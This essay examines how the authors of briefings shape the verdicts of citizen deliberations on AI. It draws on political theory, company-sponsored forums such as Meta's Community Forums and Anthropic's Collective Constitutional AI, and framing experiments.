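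Premise 4 holds even if Kitcher is right, because facts that are consistent with each other can favour opposite choices. For example, it may be true both that permission requests stop some fraud and that many customers no longer read them. A panel that learned both facts could weigh them against each other, but no panel has time to learn every fact that bears on its choice.

Barisione (2012), in *Framing a Deliberation*, doubts that participants' own experience and their questions to experts are enough to make up for a narrow briefing. He argues that "deliberative elites", the few people who structure a deliberation, set a frame that will generally keep organising the discussion even when participants hear several viewpoints and counterarguments. A frame defines the problem, and the definition tends to suggest a cause, somebody to blame and a remedy. If the problem is "interruptions", the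 cause is excessive caution and the remedy is fewer requests. The discussion can then be balanced yet cover only how many requests to remove. The article is mainly theoretical, and only experiments can show how often frames change conclusions.

### Answerability and Longino's warning about elitism

One objection to demanding that tutors answer to the public is that people rely on doctors without choosing what medical schools teach. Warren and Gastil (2015), in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?*, point out that deciding to trust someone is itself a judgment, which a person can make well or badly. Making it well requires reason to think that the other party is competent and has compatible interests. Citizens can judge this fairly easily for experts without knowing the subject, because they only need to know that a profession certifies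 its members and discredits those who are incompetent or have conflicts of interest.

Professional discipline works better against misconduct than against selective emphasis. Andrew Wakefield, who linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, lost his place on the British medical register for serious misconduct. No disciplinary body would punish a briefing author for giving two pages to fraud and one line to customers with disabilities. Warren and Gastil also think that it is much harder to judge well whom to trust in politics, where interests and values conflict. Deciding what a panel should hear about is somewhat like politics, even if an engineer decides.

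*The Democratization of Science* sets a stricter condition for delegation, which it says does not diminish democracy as long as the public decides what to delegate and to whom, and keeps control over its agents. A company that picks the tutors itself does not meet this condition. Letting the participants pick them would come closer, though the wider public would still have no say. Premise 5 is therefore truer of some arrangements than of others, so it is the premise whose truth organisers can most easily change.

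The public outside the room has another reason to care. Warren and Gastil hope that people who cannot study an issue will take their cue from a mini-public that has studied it. Irzık and Kurtulmus allow trust to pass along such a chain, but only if the people in the middle had good grounds for their own trust. So if a panel trusted its tutors without good reason, the public has no better reason to trust what the panel learned from them.

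Kitcher's ideal may give him no grounds for objecting to unanswerable tutors. Eigi reports that Longino, reviewing his 2001 book in *Science and the Common Good*, warned that a focus on the right outcomes may introduce elitism unnoticed. Even a committee or a machine could meet his 2001 standard by reaching the ideal deliberators' conclusions, so a tutor who steered a panel to those conclusions would have done nothing wrong by that standard. Kitcher replies that critics confuse the aim with the means, but this does not help here, because an ideal based only on results provides no principled objection to elitism.

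Longino's own standard concerns how people reach a conclusion. King, Morgan-Olsen and Wong, in *Identifying Difference, Engaging Dissent*, set out the four conditions she places on a community that produces knowledge:

- It has recognised forums for criticism.
- Its beliefs change in response to criticism, which she calls "uptake".
- It has public standards for judging claims.
- Its members have "tempered equality" of intellectual authority. Arguments must win unforced assent on their merits, whatever the speaker's social or economic power, and everyone counts as capable of contributing.

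Longino wrote these conditions for communities of inquirers, and participants in a mini-public have far less training than their tutors. Still, the conditions suggest that participants should be able to challenge a tutor's categories, such as what counts as an error, and that the tutor should sometimes change them. Kitcher's procedure leaves this out. King and colleagues warn that research on real deliberation shows how hard it is to get people to take other viewpoints seriously.

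### The framing that participants bring with them

A defender of tutoring can reply that nobody comes to a deliberation with unframed opinions. Before they see a briefing, participants may have watched advertisements in which an AI agent books a holiday in seconds, or read a news story about one that emptied somebody's bank account. Kitcher made a related point when Longino asked how privately funded research could become well-ordered. He replied that his ideal gives people reason to resist privatisation, because research under market pressure tends to follow the untutored preferences of the rich and powerful. Leaving people untutored would not protect them from power, so the fair comparison is between a tutor's framing and the framing they would get anyway.

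Tutors have some clear advantages in this comparison. Critics can examine a written briefing line by line, and advertisers have no duty to describe a product's drawbacks. Warren and Gastil also find that democracies support good judgments about experts much better than good judgments about partisan sources.

In other ways, slant in the media is less of a problem than slant in a briefing. News outlets with different slants may partly correct one another, and people can discount an advertisement because they know its purpose. Everyone on a panel reads the same briefing, so any slant pushes them all in the same direction, and they probably take the briefing as neutral information. The organisers then present the result as the considered judgment of the public, which gives the slant more authority than it would have in an ordinary poll. If an AI company both advertises the product and supplies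 the briefing, the briefing may just add to the framing participants have already had from the company.

The defender's reply is a good answer to anyone who rejects tutoring because it involves framing, since every alternative involves framing too. Whether a particular briefing leaves participants better off depends on who wrote it and what else the participants have seen.

### Influence, persuasion, manipulation and framing power

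Even if all five premises hold, "control" may be the wrong word for tutors' effect on the verdict. A tutor *influences* a verdict if the verdict would have been different without the tutor's contribution. A tutor may influence the vote by correcting a false belief about refunds, or by giving a talk so dull that half the audience stops listening.

Tutoring is supposed to influence participants through *persuasion by good reasons*. They change their minds because they have learned something that supports the new view, and they can explain the connection themselves. Longino's idea of unforced assent describes this well.

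*Manipulation* occurs when a tutor deliberately gets the verdict they want by exploiting a weakness in participants' judgment or hiding something participants would want to know. A tutor can do this without lying. For example, an author might put the main risk on the last page because they expect participants to be tired by then. As a rough test, a method is manipulative if it would stop working once the tutor announced it.

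*Framing power* is the ability to change a deliberation's conclusion, intentionally or not, by choosing how to present the issue. It can be easy to overlook because every reason in a briefing may be sound, and every participant may respond sensibly, even when the choice of those reasons over other sound ones decides the vote.

To control the verdict, a tutor would also have to foresee how a frame will affect participants and be able to use it to get the verdict they want. A skilled manipulator might manage this, but an honest author may not know which verdict a briefing favors. It is also slightly too strong to conclude that a verdict "expresses" the tutors' values. Suppose an author who loves speed complains so much about interruptions that irritated participants vote for extra checks. The verdict then depends on the author's values without expressing them. The premises support the more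 modest conclusion that a verdict can depend partly on what tutors think is important.

### Three thought experiments

#### Honest tutors from one school

Five security engineers brief a panel on the flight agent. They were all trained to see stolen accounts as the main danger, and they answer every question truthfully. The panel votes to require approval before every payment. If five specialists in disability access had briefed the panel instead, they might have talked about customers for whom each extra screen is an obstacle, and the panel might have required approval only for payments above $200.

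The engineers have considerable framing power, even though nobody has manipulated the panel and it has responded to good reasons. They are unlikely to notice this power because no colleague disagrees with them. Participants will naturally treat agreement among five experts as strong evidence, but the experts' shared training makes it weaker than it looks. Kitcher's procedure offers little help because the arbitrator in his 2001 book works from a record of each group's forecast when experts disagree, and here there is only one group.

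Rolin (2021) separates norms for individual scientists from norms for scientific communities. The engineers meet the individual norm of honesty, but as a group they lack the criticism from different points of view that Longino thinks necessary to keep background assumptions in check. According to Eigi, Kitcher himself gives an example of such criticism. Primatologists had concentrated on the behaviour of males, and the arrival of more women helped to widen the field's attention to females. Kitcher draws a lesson about who should belong to the scientific community, but Eigi would go further and encourage lay deliberators to criticise experts' concepts during tutoring.

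Agreement among experts is not always a warning sign. Scientists agree, because of the evidence, that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine does not cause autism, and a panel would learn little from hearing a dissenter just for variety. The five engineers, however, agree about how much attention each kind of harm deserves, which evidence alone cannot settle.

#### Two honest tutors who choose different facts

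Two similar panels consider the same four payment rules. One tutor explains how quickly a thief can spend money through a stolen account. The other explains how soon people stop reading permission requests. Both tutors are accurate and neither favors any rule, but the panels reach different verdicts. Each panel would probably have reached the other's verdict if it had heard the other tutor.

This case supports premise 4 even though no tutor was biased or acted in bad faith. It also shows that the verdict depends only partly on the tutors, since each panel applied its own values to the facts it had. A panel that didn't care about theft, for example, would have ignored the first tutor.

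The obvious remedy is to send both tutors to both panels. Issues in Science and Technology's *Judging the Science* describes a more formal version, a "science court" in which two sides recruit their own scientists and argue before a jury of randomly selected citizens. If the two panels agreed after hearing both tutors, their earlier disagreement came from missing information. But they could still be missing something, such as what the company does with its record of every purchase. Barisione similarly asks organisers for competing frames as well as counterarguments, since two opponents can agree on what the problem is.

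#### The engineer who alone knows how the system works

Only an engineer at the developer understands why the agent sometimes pays twice. The panel needs this knowledge, and the developer wants to launch the product next month.

In a footnote to the 2001 book, Kitcher asks whether everyone competent to assess a project might have an interest in the outcome. He calls this "an obvious possibility" in the real world but sets it aside because his procedure needs only imaginary experts with all the knowledge and no personal stake. Eigi objects that Kitcher never shows how real scientists, whom he describes as ambitious and partial to their own fields, could come close to this ideal. If every competent person did have a stake, a real panel that followed Kitcher's rule and disqualified them would have no experts.

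On Warren and Gastil's account, the engineer is clearly competent but may not share the panel's interests. Irzık and Kurtulmus would count the conflict of interest as a reason to withhold trust. The engineer may still be honest. Suppose the engineer says that double payments are "rare and easily refunded". The engineer might say this because it seems the most useful summary, which would be an exercise of framing power, or to keep the panel from asking about customers who never noticed the second charge, which would be manipulation. Participants hear the same words either way and have no independent source to help them tell the difference.

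Besides choosing how to present facts, the engineer can withhold them. With two tutors who choose different facts, each panel could in principle learn what the other heard. Here, if the engineer stays silent about a fact, no one else can learn it. A panel could ask the engineer only for facts, leave the options and arguments to other people, and treat an unanswered question as a reason to choose a more cautious rule. But it would still not know to ask about a fault that only the engineer has seen.

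## Who has written the briefings in AI deliberations

At least one AI company helps to write the briefings for deliberations about its own products. Meta says it develops the educational materials for its deliberations, called Community Forums, with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab and "other outside experts". Organisers usually report that outsiders checked a briefing, but they seldom say who drafted it.

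### Six deliberations

Meta held its first forum on generative AI in October 2023 with the Stanford lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the British government. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing how chatbots should behave. A control group of 1,108 other people answered the surveys without deliberating.

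A follow-up forum in October 2024 dealt with AI agents. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part.

Two more forums followed in November 2025. In the Industry-Wide Forum, which involved Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents. The other, a Meta forum, covered AI wearables, mainly glasses that can record what is in front of the wearer. It had 300 American and 250 Indian participants, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab.

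Two other exercises are useful for comparison. In October 2025 the Stanford lab held a deliberative poll about a Colorado law on AI. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project gave about 1,000 Americans almost no briefing and asked them to choose rules for a chatbot. They called their method Collective Constitutional AI.

| Deliberation | Who paid | Source of the question | Who wrote the briefing | Who checked it | Experts |
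|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, chatbots, 2023 | Meta | Meta | Meta, the Stanford lab, outside experts | Unnamed committee | Many came from the committee |
| Meta, AI agents, 2024 | Meta | Meta | Meta, the Stanford lab, outside experts | Not named | Not named |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | Not named | Issues the companies face | Not named | Named non-profits and academics | Some were reviewers |
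| Meta, AI wearables, 2025 | Meta | Meta | Meta, the Stanford lab, outside experts | Unnamed committee | Many came from the committee |
| Colorado AI law, 2025 | Not named | Proposals in the law | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic commissioned it | Research team | Research team (instructions and examples only) | Research team | None |

"Not named" means the organisers do not identify anyone in their public announcements. For Meta's own forums, the entries on payment and authorship rely on the company's general statements that it "invests" in Community Forums and helps to develop the materials. Meta gives no amounts.

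### Who chose the questions

Meta considers a topic suitable if it is significant, poses real dilemmas and affects "an entire governance category, not just a single product". These criteria are sensible, and the last one makes it harder for the company to seek a verdict on a single product launch. But Meta itself decides which topics meet them and describes no way for users to propose a topic. In 2023 it also chose the four countries, all of which have many Meta users.

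The company's interests are easier to see in the wording of the later questions. In 2024 participants had to consider "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?" Somebody who wants an agent to wait for instructions and forget each conversation has to dispute the question's premise before answering it. Meta lists a similar question for the wearables forum: "How do you think expectations of privacy evolve as Wearables become more ubiquitous?" This assumes that wearables will spread and that expectations of privacy will change to suit them. Both wordings conflict with the newDemocracy Foundation's advice not to lead participants towards an answer.

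Participants can still resist a leading question if the proposals allow it. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes 19 proposals in the 2024 forum, some of which let users actively choose whether an agent remembers them. Participants preferred those to having memory on by default.

The Industry-Wide Forum took its subject from decisions that companies were already facing. The organisers promise in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future* that the forum will improve "product market fit", build trust and legitimacy with users, and strengthen relations between companies as they develop industry standards. Learning what customers fear may well help a company build a safer agent, but organisers who want the forum to build trust have a reason to avoid questions that could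 damage that trust.

It is also unclear who was in charge. The lab writes that it "spearheaded" the forum, while Meta writes "we conducted" it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes the group as joining the lab and the companies "in convening people around the world". A participant who thought the remit too narrow would therefore not know whom to hold responsible.

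### Who wrote the options and arguments

In 2023 participants received 38 proposals with background material, arguments for and against, and video versions of the briefing. Chang and colleagues describe the design without naming who wrote any of this. Meta's general statement indicates that the company was one of the authors, but not what its staff contributed. They might only have corrected a description of how a chatbot stores conversations, which would be supplying facts. If they also wrote the arguments against storing conversations, the company had framing power over a practice it profits from.

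The wearables forum shows how much can depend on an author's small decisions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab prints three proposals about what the glasses should capture:

- The glasses always process the surroundings and decide for themselves when to record.
- The glasses work out what to record but ask permission first.
- The wearer controls the processing, and the glasses record only on command.

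The full wording is in the first person, as in "I think I should control when AI is processing my environment". Every participant therefore answers as the wearer of the glasses, although most people will more often be bystanders. The permission in the second proposal is the wearer's, and none of the three proposals gives bystanders any control.

Participants raised concerns about bystanders anyway. Some objected that constant recording disrespects people who may not want to be recorded, and others wanted wearers to get consent in shared spaces. The organisers repeated the three proposals with a different introduction, set ten years in the future when many people wear AI glasses, and found no significant change in support. So the framing did not keep participants from thinking of other considerations, but it did prevent them from using their ratings of these three proposals to say that they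 wanted bystanders to have control.

The lab also turned the briefing into a chatbot that participants could question before the event, and 56.5 percent of the Americans did. The chatbot contained only the briefing materials and refused questions they did not cover, so it could not have informed participants about any risk the briefing had left out.

Participants learned the briefing's vocabulary better than the technology. After the event, 78.7 percent of the Americans could pick an accurate description of "frontier AI", up from 51.2 percent. Only 13.4 percent could identify the kind of data that large language models use, up from 12 percent. The lab concludes that deliberation had "clarified definitions and framing" without necessarily improving people's understanding of how AI works. People with such limited technical knowledge can discuss the options they receive, but they will find it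 hard to notice a technical possibility that the briefing's author omitted.

### Who checked the briefings and supplied the experts

For the 2023 forum and the wearables forum, the organisers report that a "distinguished" advisory committee vetted the briefing. They do not name its members in their accounts of the design, so readers cannot tell whether the committee included a critic or competitor of Meta.

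The Industry-Wide Forum was more open about who checked its briefing materials. *People Shaping AI*, the organisers' report from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology (an American digital rights non-profit), and academics from two Indian institutions among those who checked the materials for balance and accuracy. An outsider can look up who funds these groups and what they have published about AI agents.

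The Collective Intelligence Project, one of the reviewers, also advised the companies, helped to convene the event and ran a survey whose findings the organisers planned to use in it. These roles gave the group a good knowledge of the subject, and there is no sign that its review was lax. Still, a reviewer that has publicly announced a partnership would find it harder to declare the briefing unfit than one with no other part in the event.

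The same people often reviewed the briefings and answered questions about them. The advisory committees supplied many of the experts for the 2023 and wearables forums, and some of the reviewers served as experts in the Industry-Wide Forum. This saves time because reviewers already know the material. But a reviewer who overlooked something in the briefing is likely to overlook it again when answering questions, like the five security engineers in the thought experiment.

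The lab calls the panellists "competing experts", while Meta calls them "industry experts". Both descriptions may be accurate, since people from rival companies can disagree. Meta also asks the panellists to clarify contested issues, present new trade-offs and correct misinformation from the discussions. Presenting trade-offs lets an expert add considerations that no participant asked about, and correcting misinformation lets an expert decide which of the participants' beliefs are false. An independent scientist and a company's product manager might do either very differently.

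In the wearables forum, a fifth of the American participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions. The platform is software that manages the speaker queue and leads each group through the proposals with their pros and cons. A majority also thought it tried to make sure the group considered opposing arguments. The question was about the platform, not the briefing, but the platform's prompts came from the same list of pros and cons as the briefing.

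### What the organisers published

The Stanford lab's reports give the wording of proposals, ratings from before and after deliberation, and comparisons with a control group. Chang and colleagues list the changes for all the proposals in an appendix. But neither their report nor the one on wearables reproduces the briefing, so readers can see how many people changed their minds without seeing the arguments they had read.

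The wearables report also leaves out some results. Its introduction describes sharing data "in exchange for AI development leading to better products and services" as a main subject of the forum. Participants rated proposals on it, including one about sharing personal financial data to get help with investments or a tax return. The report gives no overall ratings for these proposals, before or after deliberation, only a table comparing urban, suburban and rural participants. In that table, the mean rating for sharing financial data after deliberation was 4.47 in cities and 3.13 in rural areas. The lab may have left out the overall ratings by mistake or planned to publish them separately, but they concern the subject in which an AI company perhaps has the most at stake.

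Authors can also frame a result by choosing what to put first. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in the five countries broadly "supports a vision for personalized AI", provided there are suitable guardrails, and connects this to the company's plans for "personal superintelligence". CDDRL's summary begins with the value participants placed on transparency, consent, privacy and security. It adds that they were less comfortable with agents completing tasks on their own if users could not see what the agents were doing. Both summaries are compatible with the same survey, but someone who read only Meta's would think the public had mainly endorsed a product plan, while someone who read only CDDRL's would think it had mainly asked for limits.

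Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab have responded to some criticism of this kind. *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* promises more disclosure of how Meta uses the results, and calls with past participants to explain what became of their input. Meta already says that a forum on bullying in virtual reality directly influenced its decision to offer creators a tool that detects and mutes abusive speech. These promises concern what happens after a forum, and do not include naming the people who write the briefings.

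Other researchers now use the results of deliberation as a normative benchmark, so it matters more who wrote the briefings. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares chatbots' influence on people's views with the changes of opinion in four American deliberative polls, including the American part of Meta's 2023 forum. If the briefing for that forum was slanted, a chatbot with the same slant would score well.

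### A deliberation about a law

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's poll of October 2025 started from a text that a state legislature had written. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the poll focused on proposals in the Colorado Consumer AI Act. The act covered algorithms that help make decisions about people, for example in employment, health care or housing, but not chatbots. The lab brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that build or use these algorithms. The respective control groups had 273 and 67 people.

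Starting from a law reduces the organisers' power over the agenda. Elected politicians had already chosen the main options in public, and anyone can compare the poll's proposals with the act. The lab also published the briefing materials online with the final report, so critics can check the arguments. But someone still had to choose which provisions to include and write the arguments for and against each.

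The lab's page on the event lists no funder, so it is unclear whether this poll was also free of industry money. Its subject and published briefing make it look more independent than Meta's forums, but they don't show who paid for it.

A legislature can also make an agenda out of date. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), a later Colorado bill replaced the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination with a statement that existing discrimination laws apply. Companies that use these systems no longer have to complete a lengthy impact assessment or adopt a detailed policy for managing risk. The participants had therefore deliberated about stricter duties than Colorado kept.

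### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project avoided most of the problems of briefing by giving participants very little to read. They held no lectures, invited no experts and wrote no pros and cons. Participants voted on short statements in a modified version of Polis, and Anthropic used the winning statements to train a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) documents the organisers' decisions in unusual detail, so readers can trace their influence from the invitation to the finished rules.

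**Screening.** The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had neither read news about generative AI nor talked about it with family or friends. An earlier pilot without this filter had produced poor data, despite other attempts to educate participants. In effect, instead of tutoring participants, the organisers required them to have already learned something about AI from the news or conversations. Only 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large minority. Huang and colleagues assumed that this would not bias the sample too much.

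In Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the invitation reads "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The instructions explained that the rules would be used to train a chatbot and that a team of AI researchers wanted it to behave in line with the public's values, so participants knew what their votes were for. The prompt directed them to the chatbot's conduct and away from the company's decisions, such as how to use people's data or whether to release a model at all.

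The organisers wrote 21 seed statements to start the voting. Seven were directly inspired by the constitution, a list of written principles for training a model, that Anthropic already used for Claude. The others included "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" and a statement in favour of free speech, because the team wanted a range of views. In pilots without seed statements, confused participants had often proposed things outside the scope of the exercise.

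Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, because 275 statements were eventually available and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds. This is plausible for the votes, but the seeds may also have influenced the statements participants wrote. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before they could add their own. Early participants would have read most of the seeds before writing anything, and later ones read what the early participants wrote. The organisers also intended the seeds to show what a suitable statement looked like. They could have measured the effect by giving a second group different seeds, but did not.

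**Moderation.** Participants submitted 1,127 statements. Using criteria set in advance, the team removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand, and rewrote some of the rest, which left 275. Many of these changes were routine, but the team also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was true, but removing the statement meant that participants could not vote on whether a chatbot should report crimes. Their votes would have been useful to developers of AI agents, which can send messages.

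**The consensus rule.** Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups. For each statement the team then multiplied the estimated share of each group that would agree:

consensus score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

If 90 percent of both groups agree with a statement, it scores 0.81. If 99 percent of one group and 70 percent of the other agree, it scores 0.69. The rule stops the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, and it also favours statements that hardly anyone objects to.

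The cutoff was 0.723, a little above the median score of 0.70, so fewer than half of the statements passed. Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also contained 95. How much of the public's opinion was included therefore depended on the number of ideas in the company's document, not on how much agreement the team considered sufficient. Matching the counts made training less risky and the two models easier to compare, and the team acknowledges that there was no "true" reference point for the threshold.

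Three researchers merged statements that expressed similar ideas, so that repetition would not give any idea extra weight. Anthropic's constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of "harmless". The team then turned each statement into an instruction for comparing possible answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This removed the standard that every answer should be respectful, since the most respectful answer available might still be disrespectful. The training method required this form, and the researchers tried to change the wording as little as possible.

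Participants could add a great deal within these limits. Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, anyone who had cast the required votes could propose a rule in their own words. But participants could not question an expert or discuss a statement with the person who wrote it, and Huang and colleagues describe no step at which participants approved the final text.

About half of the public constitution's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. This may be because the public and the company largely agree, or because a third of the seeds came from the company's text, and the exercise cannot separate these explanations. The other half suggests that participants did more than repeat what they had read, since they put more emphasis on objectivity and on adapting to people with disabilities. The model trained on their rules showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and was about as capable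 in language and mathematics. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) presents the work as an experiment, and the company still used its own constitution for the Claude model it offered to customers.

The organisers did little tutoring but still had considerable influence over the result, mainly through their rules for sorting and counting. A briefing author would have influenced it through arguments. Because the organisers released the anonymised votes and the code, anyone who dislikes the threshold can recalculate the outcome with another one, but there is no equivalent way to recalculate the effect of a briefing that persuaded people over a weekend.

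### Whether researchers should work with companies

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) surveys deliberative projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. It examines why each company commissioned its project, what remit the company set and what resulted, and compares the projects with the broader aims of deliberative democracy.

In 2023, OpenAI gave grants to outside teams that experimented with democratic input. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes* reports that the company's call for applications described such efforts as "complements rather than substitutes" for government regulation. Grants can reduce a company's direct control over the briefing, because the grantee can write it, but the company still chooses whom to fund. Democracy Technologies also notes that these projects appeared while governments were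 still working out how to regulate AI, and asks whether people should be excited or worried.

Critics of such partnerships think they let companies present decisions made for profit as the will of the public, which some call "citizenwashing". They also object that mini-publics consult people as individuals and bypass unions, parties and social movements, which could organise opposition to a company. This matters for the briefings because, unlike the campaigns in the Citizens' Initiative Review, a company and a university that write a briefing together face no opponent unless the organisers recruit one.

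Beyond single events, Meta's AI specialists do research with the Stanford lab on using AI in deliberation, and Meta supports the "independent researchers" who evaluate data from its forums. Fishkin, who directs the lab, owns the trademark on Deliberative Polling and so has an interest in the method's reputation. The lab also holds invitation-only symposia with industry. It announced the 2026 meeting (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Understanding AI Adoption*) as a discussion of trust, AI literacy and "the challenges and obstacles people face in adopting AI". That description presents reluctance to use AI as an obstacle, but a briefing should leave participants free to decide that this reluctance is justified.

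None of these ties proves that a particular briefing was slanted. The lab has run more than 150 deliberative polls, most on subjects other than AI, and a reputation for bias would harm it. But the ties are a good reason to publish each briefing with its authors' names, so that critics can judge the text instead of guessing from those relationships whether it is biased.

Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, defends working with industry in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025). She argues that small groups inside companies already decide how AI behaves, in private and under pressure to move fast, and that even well-intentioned companies make mistakes in isolation. Public deliberation can raise questions their own teams have missed. Siu also thinks "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and wants policymakers to create incentives for public input.

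Hélène Landemore makes a related argument about speed. Her proposed assembly on the pace of AI would take time to set up, so in Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* she calls for an online consultation first. It would run through the AI platforms themselves, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach around a billion people. Landemore advised OpenAI's grant programme in 2023, but told an interviewer the following year that the AI companies' incentives are "completely misaligned with the common good".

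Siu and Landemore give good reasons to involve companies, which know their products, can reach the public and can act on what they hear. Those reasons do not justify letting a company help write the arguments. Meta could give the Stanford lab a factual account of how its glasses work, publish it, and leave the proposals and the pros and cons to authors it had neither chosen nor paid. The forum would still have the company's technical knowledge, although Meta might be less willing to pay for the forum.

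## Whether framing changes what deliberators conclude

It matters who writes a briefing if another accurate briefing would have led the same people to a different verdict. Experiments show that the framing of a single news article can change what readers conclude. It is much less certain whether this effect survives a weekend of discussion and questions to experts. Testing that would require giving different participants different briefings, and the organisers of the AI forums do not report doing so.

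### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

*Equivalence framing* means describing the same facts in different words. Suppose a panel has to decide whether a companion chatbot, a product designed to act as a friend or partner, should end every conversation after an hour. Participants could read that nine in ten users stop within an hour, or that one in ten continues for longer. The second version makes a limit sound more necessary. If votes depend on which version participants read, the difference cannot come from what they learned, because both versions contain the same information.

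*Emphasis framing* makes some considerations more prominent than others. Two authors could write accurate briefs for this panel that share a page of facts about how the chatbot works, what it stores and what it costs. The rest of the first brief focuses on loneliness. It opens with a widower who speaks to nobody from Friday to Monday, explains how long people can wait for a counsellor, and quotes users who find the chatbot comforting. The rest of the second focuses on dependence. It opens with a student who stopped seeing friends, explains that a company may earn more when users stay longer, and describes features that make the chatbot hard to leave. Each brief covers the other's main concern in one sentence.

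A participant could believe every word of both briefs and still vote differently depending on which one they had read. A simplified model of an opinion shows how:

support for the limit = (weight on loneliness × effect on loneliness) + (weight on dependence × effect on dependence)

Suppose a participant scores the limit at −4 for its effect on lonely users and +6 for its effect on dependent ones. If the loneliness brief leads them to put 70 percent of the weight on loneliness, the weighted total is −1 and they oppose the limit. If the dependence brief leads them to reverse the weights, the total is +3 and they support it. They expect the limit to have the same effects in both cases.

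This kind of change is harder to judge than an equivalence effect. Someone who had never thought about dependence learns something from the dependence brief and perhaps ought to give dependence more weight, but they would also have learned something from the loneliness brief.

### An experiment with and without discussion

Most framing studies show people one frame and ask for their opinion straight away. Druckman and Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, also had participants discuss the issue. In spring 2001 they recruited 261 people, mostly students, at a large public university in the United States. The topic was the McCain–Feingold bill, which would ban "soft money", the unlimited donations that American political parties could then accept.

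A control group of 49 people only filled in a questionnaire. Everyone else read one of two articles made to look like pages from the *New York Times* website. Both articles described the bill and gave the main argument on each side: supporters wanted to limit the influence of special interests, and opponents feared for free speech. The articles differed only in the headline and in a closing passage, where a law professor argued that one of these concerns should come first. Because they presented both sides, the articles were more like a briefing than an advertisement.

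Some readers then went straight to the questionnaire, while others first joined a small group, usually of four people. Each member could state a view, and the group then talked freely for up to six minutes. Everyone in an "unmixed" group had read the same article, while in "mixed" groups two members had read the free-speech article and two had read the special-interests article. Participants rated their support for the bill from 1 to 7, and the control group averaged 4.52.

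| What participants did | Read free-speech article | Read special-interests article | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read alone | 4.53 | 5.28 | 0.75 |
| Read, then talked in an unmixed group | 4.57 | 5.24 | 0.67 |
| Read, then talked in a mixed group | 4.66 | 4.81 | 0.15 |

Talking to people who had read the same article left the gap almost unchanged. Druckman and Nelson had expected it to grow, because like-minded groups often become more extreme. The gap was no longer statistically significant in groups that mixed readers of different articles, and Druckman and Nelson conclude that conversation between people who have seen different frames eliminates the effect.

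The first of these findings is firmer than the second. In the unmixed groups the gap was only marginally significant, even on a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass because it looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. But when Druckman and Nelson analysed the unmixed groups together with the people who read alone, the effect of the article was clear. For the mixed groups, a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a range of about −0.7 to 1.0 for the true gap, so mixed discussion may have removed the effect or left most of it in place. Druckman and Nelson do not report a test of whether 0.15 is reliably smaller than 0.67, and with fewer than 70 people in each kind of discussion, the difference could easily be chance.

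The study also gives some evidence of how framing works. Among people who read alone, the special-interests article led them to put more weight on limiting special interests and less on free speech, and these weights predicted their support for the bill. The articles also changed beliefs about the bill's effect on free speech, but that change did not affect overall support. This matches the companion chatbot example, where the weights change and the expected effects stay the same.

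Framing had less effect on people who habitually form opinions about everything, probably because they already had a view of the bill. Once the analysis controlled for that habit, people who knew more about politics were more affected, perhaps because they could see how the emphasised point connected to the bill. Participants in an AI forum may be quite susceptible to framing, since many have no settled view on questions such as whether smart glasses should ask before recording, and the briefing gives them the knowledge to see how an emphasised point bears on the issue.

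Ten days later Druckman and Nelson surveyed the people who had read alone or talked in unmixed groups, and about half replied. The gap had shrunk to 0.41 and was no longer statistically significant, so framing effects may fade quickly. But if a deliberative poll holds its closing survey at the end of the event, the commissioner receives opinions recorded before any fading can happen.

### A panel whose members all read the same brief

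Organisers carefully recruit panels that are diverse in age, income and region, but usually give everyone the same briefing. This makes every small group what Druckman and Nelson call "unmixed", however varied its members are.

The comparison is not exact. Participants in a forum talk for hours rather than six minutes, and they can question experts. They may also raise considerations from their own work and lives that no briefing mentioned. But a forum repeats its frame in the briefing, the group discussions and the closing survey, far more often than a single article can.

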